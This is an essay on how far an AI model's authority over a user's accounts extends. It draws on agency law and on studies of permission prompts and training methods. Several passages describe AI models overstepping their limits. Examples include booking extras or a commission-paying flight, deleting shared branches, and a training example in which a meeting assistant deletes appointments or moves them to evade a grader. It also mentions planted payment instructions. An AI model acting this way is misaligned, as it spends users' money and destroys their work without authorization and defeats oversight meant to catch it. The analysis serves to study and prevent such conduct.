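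Ratifying one act also doesn't by itself permit the next. But Rachael's mechanics got their authority from her silence, and a user who repeatedly lets an unrequested step pass may likewise give a reasonable assistant grounds to repeat it. If the user is happy with this dinner but doesn't want more surprises, she should say so, and an assistant with a memory should record both the approval and the limit.

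### The power of attorney

The closest legal equivalent to giving an assistant full authority is a general power of attorney, which can cover nearly everything the principal could do in person. Many American states base their rules on the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws.

Even the broadest wording doesn't grant every power. *Don't Get Burned*, an article on Colorado's version of the Act, considers a document that says "I grant my agent the authority to do anything I could do". This should give the agent all the general powers, such as dealing with insurance, lawsuits, retirement plans and taxes. It doesn't give the agent what lawyers call the hot powers, because section 201 requires the document to grant each of those expressly.

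Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2019) shows what most of them are. Without an express grant, an agent can't:

- create, change or end a trust set up during the principal's lifetime
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass shared property to the surviving owner
- create or change a beneficiary designation, which names who receives something like a life insurance payout
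- delegate the authority to someone else
- waive the principal's right to benefit from a joint annuity.

The uniform Act adds powers that the principal holds on behalf of others, such as those of a trustee, and lets states add the power to refuse property.

These acts can drain the principal's property or change who inherits it. Another reason NCCUSL put some of the protection into the document itself is that outsiders don't have to investigate what the agent is doing. Banks and others often refused to deal with people who held powers of attorney, so the Act penalises unjustified refusals and, in return, doesn't require outsiders to check. This reasoning applies well to software. The drafters also drew on a survey of practising lawyers, with 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, in which more than 70% favoured requiring the document to state any authority to make gifts.

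A mail service or online shop that accepts an assistant's credentials is in much the same position as the bank. Someone who connects an assistant to a whole account could therefore keep a list of hot powers, which no general phrase such as "handle my email" would cover. The list could reasonably include giving away money or private files, changing who can recover the account, permanently deleting things, and passing the task to another AI agent along with the credentials.

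A list like this isn't enough, because an agent with general authority over property can sell the principal's house without using any power on it. The Act also regulates how agents use their powers. Under section 114, the agent must act in good faith, within the scope of the grant, and in line with the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise in the principal's best interest. The power of attorney can't remove these duties, but it can limit the agent's liability for breaking them, except where the agent acts dishonestly, with an improper motive, or with reckless indifference to the principal's interests.

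An agent authorized to do "anything I could do" must still do what the principal would reasonably expect. This is strong evidence against the full-authority rule, because people who sign documents with such wording deliberately give away as much authority as they can, and the law still limits how the agent may use it.

Some of this protection exists for people who can't look after themselves. Many principals sign a power of attorney in case they lose the capacity to manage their affairs, which explains why the agent falls back on their best interest. An assistant can usually ask its user instead. But the agent has the same duties, including the duty to follow the principal's expectations, while the principal is still well. Under the Act, a power of attorney takes effect as soon as the principal signs it, unless it says otherwise.

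### A flight for under 400 euros

For example, a user in Dublin writes to her assistant, "book me a flight to the conference for under 400 euros". Her email contains a registration for a conference in Lisbon that starts on Tuesday morning. The assistant can use her email, calendar and saved cards, and has booked work trips for her before.

| Possible action | Authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a €340 economy ticket that arrives on Monday evening | Express | She asked for this, and it is under her limit |
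| Look up the conference's dates and location in her email | Implied | The assistant can't choose a flight without them |
| Give the airline her passport details | Implied | The airline requires them for the journey |
| Accept the airline's standard conditions | Implied | Passengers can't buy a ticket otherwise |
| Pay with the card she uses for work trips | Implied | Someone has to pay, and her past bookings show how |
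| Buy a €430 ticket because the cheaper ones have sold out | Unauthorized | Her limit rules it out |
| Add travel insurance for €25 | Unauthorized | She can make the trip without it |
| Book a hotel near the venue | Unauthorized | She asked only for a flight |
| Apply for the airline's credit card to get €50 off | Unauthorized | It commits her to something unrelated |

The airline's conditions resemble the purchase agreement for Paul's books, and the credit card resembles the arbitration clause. Both would help her get to Lisbon, and the card would even save her money. But a request for a flight doesn't cover the credit check and new debt that would come with the card.

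Whether the request covered the hotel depends on how she phrased it. If she had asked the assistant to arrange her trip, booking a room would have been an ordinary part of the task. In a later article, Desai and Riedl give a still broader request, for a two-week holiday in Bora Bora with beach time and "some cool experiences". The assistant would find it hard to carry out that request without choosing hotels and outings, so it would have much more implied authority.

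Context can also move an action from one row to another. If she has bought insurance on each of her last ten work trips, she probably expects the assistant to add it, as long as the total stays under €400. If she once told the assistant to stop buying it, those ten trips are no longer evidence that she wants it.

The price limit presumably covers everything she has to pay, so a €385 fare with a compulsory €30 charge is over it. Even within the limit, the assistant should have a reason to pay more. In the overnight-mail example, Riedl and Desai think an agent could reasonably pay $95 for a courier that seems more reliable than a $75 postal service. Likewise, the assistant could choose a €380 direct flight over a €310 one with a long wait in Madrid. A €380 flight would be harder to justify if it only left ten minutes later than an equally good one for €310.

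Without the limit, the assistant still wouldn't have been free to pay any price. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping assistant that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. They suggest that a request for groceries implies an instruction to buy at the best price, but admit that this is hard to apply when, for instance, bird flu has just raised prices.

An assistant can also fail its user in a subtler way while staying within the limit. Suppose it finds two equally good flights for €340 and €390 and books the more expensive one because the airline pays the assistant's maker a commission. The user sees a price under €400 and has no reason to complain. Riedl and Desai describe a purchase like this and point out that a human agent would have breached the duty of loyalty. The user left the choice of airline open only so that the assistant could choose well for her.

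The hardest question may be whether to book a return. She mentioned only a flight to the conference. But most people who fly to a conference also fly home, and airlines often sell the two flights together, so the assistant could reasonably assume she wants a return for €360 if her calendar shows her in Dublin on Friday. If it shows a week in Porto with friends, a return from Lisbon would be a mistake. If the calendar is empty, the assistant should ask her.

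### Software has no legal duties

The assistant isn't an agent in the legal sense, which is a problem for all of this. Kleinberger says a computer program can't be a legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on Inyoung Cheong's website, argues that borrowing agency law for AI is misleading and even risky.

Cheong argues in part that software is not a legal actor. It can't make agreements, own property or lose a licence, and programming it to behave dutifully doesn't place it under a duty. Agency law also works largely by deterrence. A human broker stays within her instructions partly because she could otherwise lose her savings or reputation. An AI system has neither, so no court can make the assistant pay the extra €30 for the €430 ticket.

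A human agent normally owes undivided loyalty to one principal, but several parties shape an AI assistant: the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who writes instructions for the product, and the user. When the developer's instructions conflict with the user's, the developer's often take priority for reasons of safety and security. Cheong doesn't think the assistant should be loyal to the user alone, because it would then help her do illegal or harmful things. A user who thinks of the assistant as her legal agent may trust it more than she should, while the provider's terms of service limit what she can claim when it fails.

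It can even be unclear who the principal is. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book her a flight for under $300. The agent serves her but acts for the airline, so legally she is at best the other party to the deal. The method for reading requests assumes that the assistant works for the person making them, which is worth checking.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, accept much of this. They agree that software is not a human agent and that applying agency law to it directly is not the best way to manage it. They propose to use the law as a specification of "harms to avoid and goals to meet" and let engineers work out how to meet it. For example, they want developers who train a model to align with human values to include loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, because current practice leaves them out.

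They also argue that software can sometimes do better than legal penalties. A human agent can overspend and pay damages later, whereas a payment service can refuse any charge over €400. This works well for limits someone can state as a number, but it helps less with the insurance or the hotel, where the difficulty is knowing what she wanted.

The reply shows that section 2.02 can be used to interpret requests. The section describes how a reasonable person would understand an instruction, and one can compare an assistant's choices with that understanding whether or not the assistant could be sued. The requirement that the agent actually believe it has authority is harder to apply, because it is unclear what would count as a belief in a language model, but most of the interpretation can rely on the reasonableness standard alone.

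Cheong's argument is stronger on who is responsible for mistakes. Cheong considers treating the assistant as a subagent, someone to whom an agent passes on part of the work, but a subagent must be personally liable to the principal, and software can't be. The only arrangement Cheong finds plausible is one where the provider is the legal agent and takes full responsibility for what the assistant does. The provider could use Desai and Riedl's specification to work out what the assistant should have done with the €400, but the specification doesn't make the provider pay when the assistant spends €430.

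## Deciding when to ask the user first

If the traveller's calendar doesn't show whether she wants a return flight, the assistant can ask her. Answering one question takes her little effort, but an assistant that asked about every doubtful step would be hardly worth using, so the assistant needs a way to tell which doubts to ask her about.

One approach is to compare the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) credit the computer scientist Eric Horvitz with early models of this kind for single decisions.

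### A rule for acting or asking

Suppose the assistant is considering a step that the request may or may not cover. Let p be the chance that the user approves of the step, B her gain if she does, L her loss if she doesn't, and c the time she loses by answering a question. B, L and c are measured in minutes of her time.

- Acting without asking is worth pB − (1 − p)L.
- Asking is worth pB − c, because she gets the benefit if she approves, stops the step if she doesn't, and spends the time answering either way.
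- Leaving the step alone is worth 0.

The values of acting and asking both include the average benefit, pB, so it cancels out when we compare them. Asking is better than acting when (1 − p)L > c, meaning the average loss from going ahead unasked is greater than the burden of the question. Asking must also be better than doing nothing, which requires pB > c.

For example, a programmer tells her assistant to tidy up a project before its release. The assistant is 95% sure she would want it to reformat a messy file, and just as sure she would want it to delete a branch (a separate line of work on the code) that looks abandoned. Answering a question would take her one minute.

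Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that its user wants something done, and asking her would take one minute. If it reformats a file and she didn't want that, she needs two minutes to undo it. The average loss from going ahead is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, so the assistant should go ahead. If it deletes a branch she still needed, she loses 200 minutes rebuilding the work. The average loss is then 0.05 × 200 = 10 minutes, so the assistant should ask. It would have to be more than 99.5% sure before deleting the branch without asking. At 95%, it should ask whenever a mistake would take her more than 20 minutes to fix.

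These numbers are invented, but the branch example is plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The assistant listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The rule applies only where the assistant can reasonably read the request as covering the step. For anything else, such as the flowers for the user's mother, the assistant can only ask or leave the matter alone, however high p is. Within a request, the rule allows some mistakes. Fifty steps like the reformatting will probably include two or three that the user didn't want, but correcting them all takes about five minutes on average, while answering fifty questions would take fifty minutes.

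An assistant can often change the numbers before it decides whether to ask. If it saves a copy of the branch first, L falls to the minute or two she needs to restore it. It can also look for the answer itself, for instance by checking whether the branch's changes are already in the main version of the code. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy for an agent that can either search for missing information or ask a person. Under that policy, the agent searches until a certain number of attempts have failed, then asks. That number depends on the burden of getting an answer and how long the agent expects to wait for it. When the burden is small, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while it waits.

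When an assistant asks the user first, the wait for a reply can matter more than the minute the user spends answering. If an airline cancels a flight at two in the morning, the last seat on the next one may be gone before the traveller wakes up and sees the question.

Long tasks raise L because the assistant builds later steps on an early mistake. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents and repair their errors. Checking along the way, instead of only at the end, cut the time to finish by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Their model covers errors in general, not authority, but an assistant that books a trip to the wrong city and then a hotel there has the same problem.

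### When users approve without reading

Anthropic's figures suggest that users do not always give the right answer, although the rule so far assumes they do. In March 2026 the company reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, the requests for approval that appear before an action. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

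A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of these actions are presumably harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. To test how carefully people review requests, someone has to show them one they ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would block a dangerous command at a permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

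The testers also blocked the command less often later in a session, with the rate falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates compare different people rather than tracking one person as they tire.

Real users may do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to protect. Anthropic also had an interest in manual review looking bad, because it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. But even if real users catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they still miss more than half.

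The rule must therefore include d, the chance that the user refuses a step she doesn't want. A question prevents only that share of the loss, so asking beats acting when d(1 − p)L > c. With the testers' 13.6%, asking about the branch prevents an average loss of 1.36 minutes, barely more than the minute it takes. With the 5% seen after many prompts, it prevents half a minute and is no longer worthwhile. At the 13.6% rate, the loss above which asking is better rises from 20 minutes to almost two and a half hours.

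Leaving the branch alone is often better than asking to delete it or deleting it without asking. When the user answers reliably, asking is worthwhile if the deletion would save her just over a minute. When she misses 86% of unwanted deletions, asking loses her an average of 8.6 minutes, on top of the time the question takes, so the deletion has to save her more than ten minutes. Removing an old branch rarely saves that much, so the assistant should leave it there and mention it in its report.

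Each question may also make the user's next answer worse, which the one-minute estimate doesn't include. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes less reliable with each one after that. When the software sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation involved no people, and its result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. Evidence from Anthropic's testers gives that assumption some support.

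Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Adding prompts for safety may therefore lead users to turn them all off.

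### Prompts, automatic review and standing rules

Programmers see far more prompts than most people, so Yan tested people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. It proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

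Yan compared three designs. One group of participants approved or denied every action. A second had an AI reviewer that let eight required actions through and passed the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

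| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automatic reviewer referred every case of overreach to a person, but people then approved almost half of them. Even a reviewer that misses no overreach gives limited protection if people approve what it flags.

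Standing rules let people decide calmly and in advance, but most participants used them to put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, the "allow" rules let through 15, and participants approved the other 133 themselves.

The breadth of the categories explains part of this. The deletion category covered both a duplicate itinerary that the task required the assistant to remove and an old work timesheet that it didn't. Anyone who chose "never" for deletion also blocked the required one, and "never" rules blocked 11 required actions in all. However, 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without blocking anything useful. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule.

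This group approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, while the others approved 40% and 46%, and the reason is less clear. People who strongly objected to a category could block it with a rule, so the prompts about it went to people more willing to approve. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less overreach even counting automatic blocks. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that anything still reaching them has passed some check, but Yan's data can't show whether they do. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the random assignment had ended, but the difference was just as large among those assigned at random.

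Some of these approvals may have been sensible. A user who approves a step beforehand authorizes it, as Bernice did with the full-price drinks. Participants approved calling the airport to confirm the flight in 98 of 109 prompts, and many may have liked the idea. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the task, participants in the standing-rules group had said that the assistant should never do certain things. When it later asked to do them, they agreed in 24 of 56 cases. They might have changed their minds, or they might have paid little attention in a simulation where nothing was at stake.

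Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. A company therefore can't use its customers' sense of control as evidence that its prompts protect them.

### Asking too little and asking too much

Although prompts work this badly, Reddit users in one study complained more often about agents that didn't ask than about agents that asked needlessly. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. Of 6,623 such complaints, 276 (4.2%) were about an agent that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 (1.2%) were about an agent that asked when it should have gone ahead.

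The ratio of more than three to one doesn't show how often either happens, because people post about a deleted database more readily than about a tedious question. The researchers also left out complaints about a product's interface, which may exclude much of the annoyance with permission prompts, since these often come from the harness rather than the model. When they asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the answers had almost no relation to the Reddit counts.

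The same users' ratings of seriousness are more useful. They rated needless asking among the mildest of 23 kinds of failure, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated failing to ask as more serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, but the ratings fit the rule's assumption that a question usually does much less harm than an unwanted step with lasting effects. They also suggest that users will forgive an occasional unnecessary question.

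### Better ways to ask

An assistant that rarely asks can put more care into each question. One promising method is to ask about the plan before starting instead of about each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those rejections surely concern the plan's quality, not its scope, but they show that people read plans and object to them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a coding agent, Devin, that stops for approval of its plan and again when it submits the finished code.

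Approving a plan helps only if the assistant sticks to it. In Mittal and colleagues' collection, 11.5% of complaints were about agents that departed from the expected course of the work, often a plan the user had accepted. An assistant should ask the user before departing significantly from the plan.

When the assistant asks about a single step, the prompt should show what the step will do. One prompt in the file study asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Sometimes even an accurate description of the step isn't enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The assistant copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right,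 and the user can't see the problem without knowing how the assistant made the file.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. With a screen that repeated the user's original restriction and showed the combined effect of the assistant's steps, they approved 24.2%. However, the median decision with that screen took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

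The better screen is worth using for the branch. Suppose deleting the branch would save the programmer 15 minutes. The screen cuts the average loss from unwanted deletions by about three minutes, while the extra reading and the wrongly refused deletions lose the programmer a little over one. For the reformatted file, it would cut the loss by two seconds but take 17 seconds longer to read. So assistants should use such screens only for steps that could do real damage.

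Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which probably kept participants more alert than a user who sees one unsafe request in several hundred.

The ways a user can answer need as much thought as the question. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend showing the user whether she can reverse an action, and letting her say whether she is refusing only that action or the whole approach. If the programmer refuses to let the assistant delete one branch, her refusal should make clear whether the assistant may ask to delete the next one.

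They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve out of fatigue. Fifty quick approvals are weaker evidence than Rachael's silence about her mechanics' discounts, because the user may not know what she approved. Yan suggests that an assistant could instead propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one colleague but not to new recipients. For reversible steps, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and a way to undo the step afterwards. Nobody in the experiment tried either idea.

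Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is reasonable if such reviews are rare enough to get people's full attention, which an employer can check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. It also suggests tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time, which could mean that they have stopped checking. The share of planted errors that people catch estimates d, so an employer can use it to apply the act-or-ask rule with figures from its own staff instead of Anthropic's testers.

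## Training a model to stay within what the user meant

How a developer trains a model also affects whether the assistant stops to ask. After teaching a model to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. If the grader checks only whether the task got done, going beyond what the user meant doesn't lower the model's score.

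Suppose a company trains an assistant to arrange meetings. In each practice task, a simulated user wants an hour this week when six people can meet. The assistant can search for a free hour or make one by deleting other appointments from the user's calendar. She could delete them herself, but she never asked the assistant to. The assistant books the meeting in 95% of tasks when it is willing to delete appointments, and in 70% when it only searches. If it gets one point for a booked meeting and none for a failure, training will push the model towards deleting appointments, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

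The company can deduct a penalty, k, whenever the grader catches a shortcut. If it catches half of them, the shortcut earns 0.95 − 0.5k, which is less than 0.70 only when k is greater than 0.5, or half of what a completed task earns. A penalty above 0.25 would be enough if the grader caught every shortcut, but it would have to be above 2.5 if the grader caught one in ten.

These figures assume that the model takes the shortcut every time. A cleverer model would search honestly first and delete appointments only in the 30% of tasks where the search fails. It would still book 95% of the meetings but risk the penalty less than a third as often, earning 0.95 − 0.15k. The penalty would then have to exceed 1.67 to deter the shortcut.

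Which half the grader catches also matters. Suppose it always detects a deleted appointment but never detects one that the assistant has moved to next month. The model can then avoid the penalty by moving appointments instead of deleting them, and no increase in k will prevent that.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the model Kimi K3, reports that the model is excessively proactive and sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it runs into a small problem or an ambiguous request. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), Moonshot speculates that training on long tasks is the cause. That guess would fit the calendar example, since a long task contains many obstacles and may end in a single score.

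### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Employers faced this problem before AI developers did. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare the reward a designer gives an AI system to a contract. Contracts leave things out because people can't foresee every situation, writing everything down takes too long, and courts couldn't check some of the terms. Rewards leave things out for much the same reasons.

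One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward includes no penalty for doing so. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases would still walk around it, because the law and ordinary social norms add implied terms to the contract that the robot's reward lacks.

They also draw on economic research into jobs that an employer can only partly measure. If a company pays generously for the part it can measure, its employees will neglect the rest, so a weaker incentive can produce better work overall. Similarly, if the meeting assistant earned two points for a booked meeting instead of one, the penalty would have to double to keep deterring the shortcut. A developer that can't reliably detect overreach may therefore do better by rewarding completion less.

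Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote before chatbots came into wide use, and missing knowledge of implied terms is now less of a problem. A current model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of their assistants, and it could probably explain why deleting someone's appointments is rude. But a model that can correctly describe an implied term can still break it if training has rewarded it for doing so.

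### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) required an assistant with a complex task to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI wanted each scope recorded, including the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest finishing time, so that software could enforce it.

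The assistant had to keep to the scope even when going outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest. Any AI agents it passed work to had to keep to the same scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to arrange a business trip to London and book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant sends one message asking her to confirm the dates, the hotel area, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. The user never mentioned a budget, so the assistant proposes one that she can correct.

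A separate part of the 2025 edition dealt with side effects. OpenAI wanted the model to keep its actions proportionate to the task and easy to reverse where possible, and to make a backup before any step that can't be undone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model should weigh these considerations against others, such as finishing quickly, because no mechanical rule covers every case.

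OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model should understand what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

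OpenAI guards against models using this as a licence to act on their own guesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two editions and quotes a new passage on users who might change their minds on reflection. The model may point out what a user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. This is the distinction between likely approval and authorization. OpenAI also added that a model may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly.

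The new edition covers information from earlier conversations in more detail. In one example, reported in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026), a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. She has told it in another conversation that she is pregnant, and it should leave this out of the message. The pregnancy may well be why she wants a different restaurant, and the assistant can use it to choose one. But she confided it for a different purpose, and asking for a message to her colleagues doesn't authorize the assistant to tell them.

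The duty to limit side effects used to be a root-level rule, which only OpenAI could change. It is now a user-level rule, which a user can set aside by saying so. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an assessment from the AI model Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference. The change makes sense for effects on the user's own property. If she tells the assistant to erase a folder permanently and keep no copy, it should do that. The change is harder to justify when the side effects reach her colleagues, who haven't agreed to them.

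Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's character. Anthropic wants Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within what its principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users) have asked and authorized. Because waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time, Anthropic encourages Claude to keep working in ways that are easy to reverse. If Claude can't see how to do a task as specified, Anthropic would much rather it say so than get around a safeguard.

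The scoring has to reflect that preference too. When the meeting assistant's honest search has failed, reporting the failure scores zero, while deleting an appointment would still get the meeting booked about 83% of the time. With a penalty of one point and a grader that catches half of the deletions, deleting scores about a third of a point on average, so an honest report would have to score more than that.

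OpenAI and Anthropic would want the same behaviour in most of these cases and differ mainly in method. Mowshowitz thinks the gap has widened, with OpenAI writing principles and rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. A written scope is easier to check, but it covers only what somebody thought to include, so character matters most in situations nobody foresaw. Someone setting up an assistant could combine the two approaches by recording the limits that fit into a form and preferring a model with good judgment about the rest.

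### Examples and graders

A developer can teach a model to stay within what the user meant by showing it many actions, each labelled as acceptable or not. The label should record whether the user's request covered the action. If it recorded whether she would approve, the model would learn to do things she hadn't asked for, such as sending her mother flowers. The people or models doing the labelling also need to see the request and its context, since deleting an appointment is right after "clear my Thursday" and wrong after "find a free hour on Thursday".

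*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of contrast in its data for training a small model to watch an AI agent that operates a phone and block actions that exceed the user's authorization. This guard is separate from the assistant, but its labels and scoring could also be used to train an assistant. The researchers built 32 apps that record the effect of every tap, so they could tell which step had broken the user's limits. They collected 21,605 steps from 2,239 runs, and paired each harmful run with a harmless one in which the agent performs the same operation, either because the user asked for it or because the forbidden content was gone. Without such pairs, the guard might learn that sending money is wrong, rather than that this user didn't ask for this payment.

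The guard also has to learn when to step in. In one example, a user has authorized a transfer to someone whose phone number appears in a WhatsApp message. The agent reads the number at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6 and confirms the payment at step 9. Blocking the agent at step 2 would stop a legitimate transfer, and blocking after step 9 would be too late. Reinforcement learning scores the guard's decision to block as follows:

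| Stage of the transfer | Guard blocks | Guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent picks the wrong recipient | −1 | +1 |
| After that, but before it confirms the payment | 0 | 0 |
| When it confirms the payment | +2 | −2 |

The guard gets no reward or penalty for blocking in the middle stage because a block there is justified but not yet urgent. The penalty for failing to block an unauthorized payment is twice the penalty for interfering too early, based on the judgment that such a payment is worse than an interruption.

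On a test set of 210 harmful runs, mostly in apps that were not in the training data, the trained guard stopped 76.2% of violations. The same base model, with instructions but without this training, stopped 64.5%. Training had a larger effect on how often the guard intervened too soon, which fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. So the training mainly taught the guard not to intervene until something had gone wrong.

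If a grader caught 76.2% of shortcuts in the calendar example, a penalty of about a third of a point would deter a model that always took the shortcut. Deterring a model that used it only as a last resort would take a penalty of about 1.1 points. However, most of the MobileGrail runs involve attacks, such as a planted instruction to pay somebody else. An overeager assistant that deletes appointments leaves no suspicious text, so a grader might catch fewer of these cases.

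### Stating the authorization in the input

Another method is to tell the model who is allowed to do what and train it to check before it acts. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches permission labels to the user, each document and each tool. Before answering or using a tool, the model must write out which permissions the task needs, which the user has, and whether they match.

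The training data contains three kinds of case. In the first, the user has all the permissions the task needs, and the model carries it out. In the second, the user has some permissions but not the right ones, and in the third, the user is a member of the public with no permissions. The model refuses in both. Li and colleagues built these cases from existing datasets by swapping the permission labels and the answers. One dataset consists of commands to a phone, with 5,794 training examples and 640 test examples. Its permission labels separate reading from writing, and communication from other functions.

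They trained three fairly small models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). On phone commands that the user was allowed to give, the models were right 94.5% to 96.1% of the time, within a percentage point of the accuracy of models that had learned the same tasks without permission checks. The models refused nearly all requests from users who lacked the right permission.

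The researchers then rewrote forbidden requests to make them more persuasive, for instance by citing an expert's endorsement. When the user had the wrong permissions, no more than 0.27% of these requests succeeded against any model. The smallest model resisted them less well when the user had no permissions, and one style of request succeeded against it 9.1% of the time.

The written check also appears to control what the model does. When the researchers inserted a false statement into the check, such as a permission mismatch where there was none, the smallest model went from refusing none of the permitted requests to refusing all of them. This makes the check useful to an auditor, because a check that had no effect on the answer would not explain it. But one wrong line in the check can also stop legitimate work. The method also made one model less accurate on a broad test of academic knowledge,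 where it answered 57.0% of permitted questions correctly, compared with 67.3% after ordinary training.

For an assistant, the method's main limitation is that the labels record what the user may do, not what she intends. A model trained on them would therefore learn to follow the full-authority rule. If the user may write to her calendar, for example, the check counts it as a match when the assistant deletes her appointments to make room for a meeting, even if she wanted to keep them.

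A developer could use the same format but replace the user's permissions with the scope of the current request, such as "may read the calendar, may add one meeting, may not change existing appointments", and train the model to compare each action with that scope. The limits could come from OpenAI's proposed record of permitted tools, costs and times. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and it would be harder than what they did because somebody has to work out each scope from an ordinary request. If the model wrote the list itself, it could give itself too much authority and still comply with the list.

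### Training a model to ask

The rule for acting or asking can also shape the reward. Suppose the meeting assistant can ask the user whether it may delete an appointment. If she agrees, it books the meeting 95% of the time. If she refuses, it continues within her limits and books it 70% of the time. If she agrees with probability p and the grader deducts c points for asking, then asking earns 0.70 + 0.25p − c on average. This is more than the 0.70 earned by the honest search alone when c is less than 0.25p.

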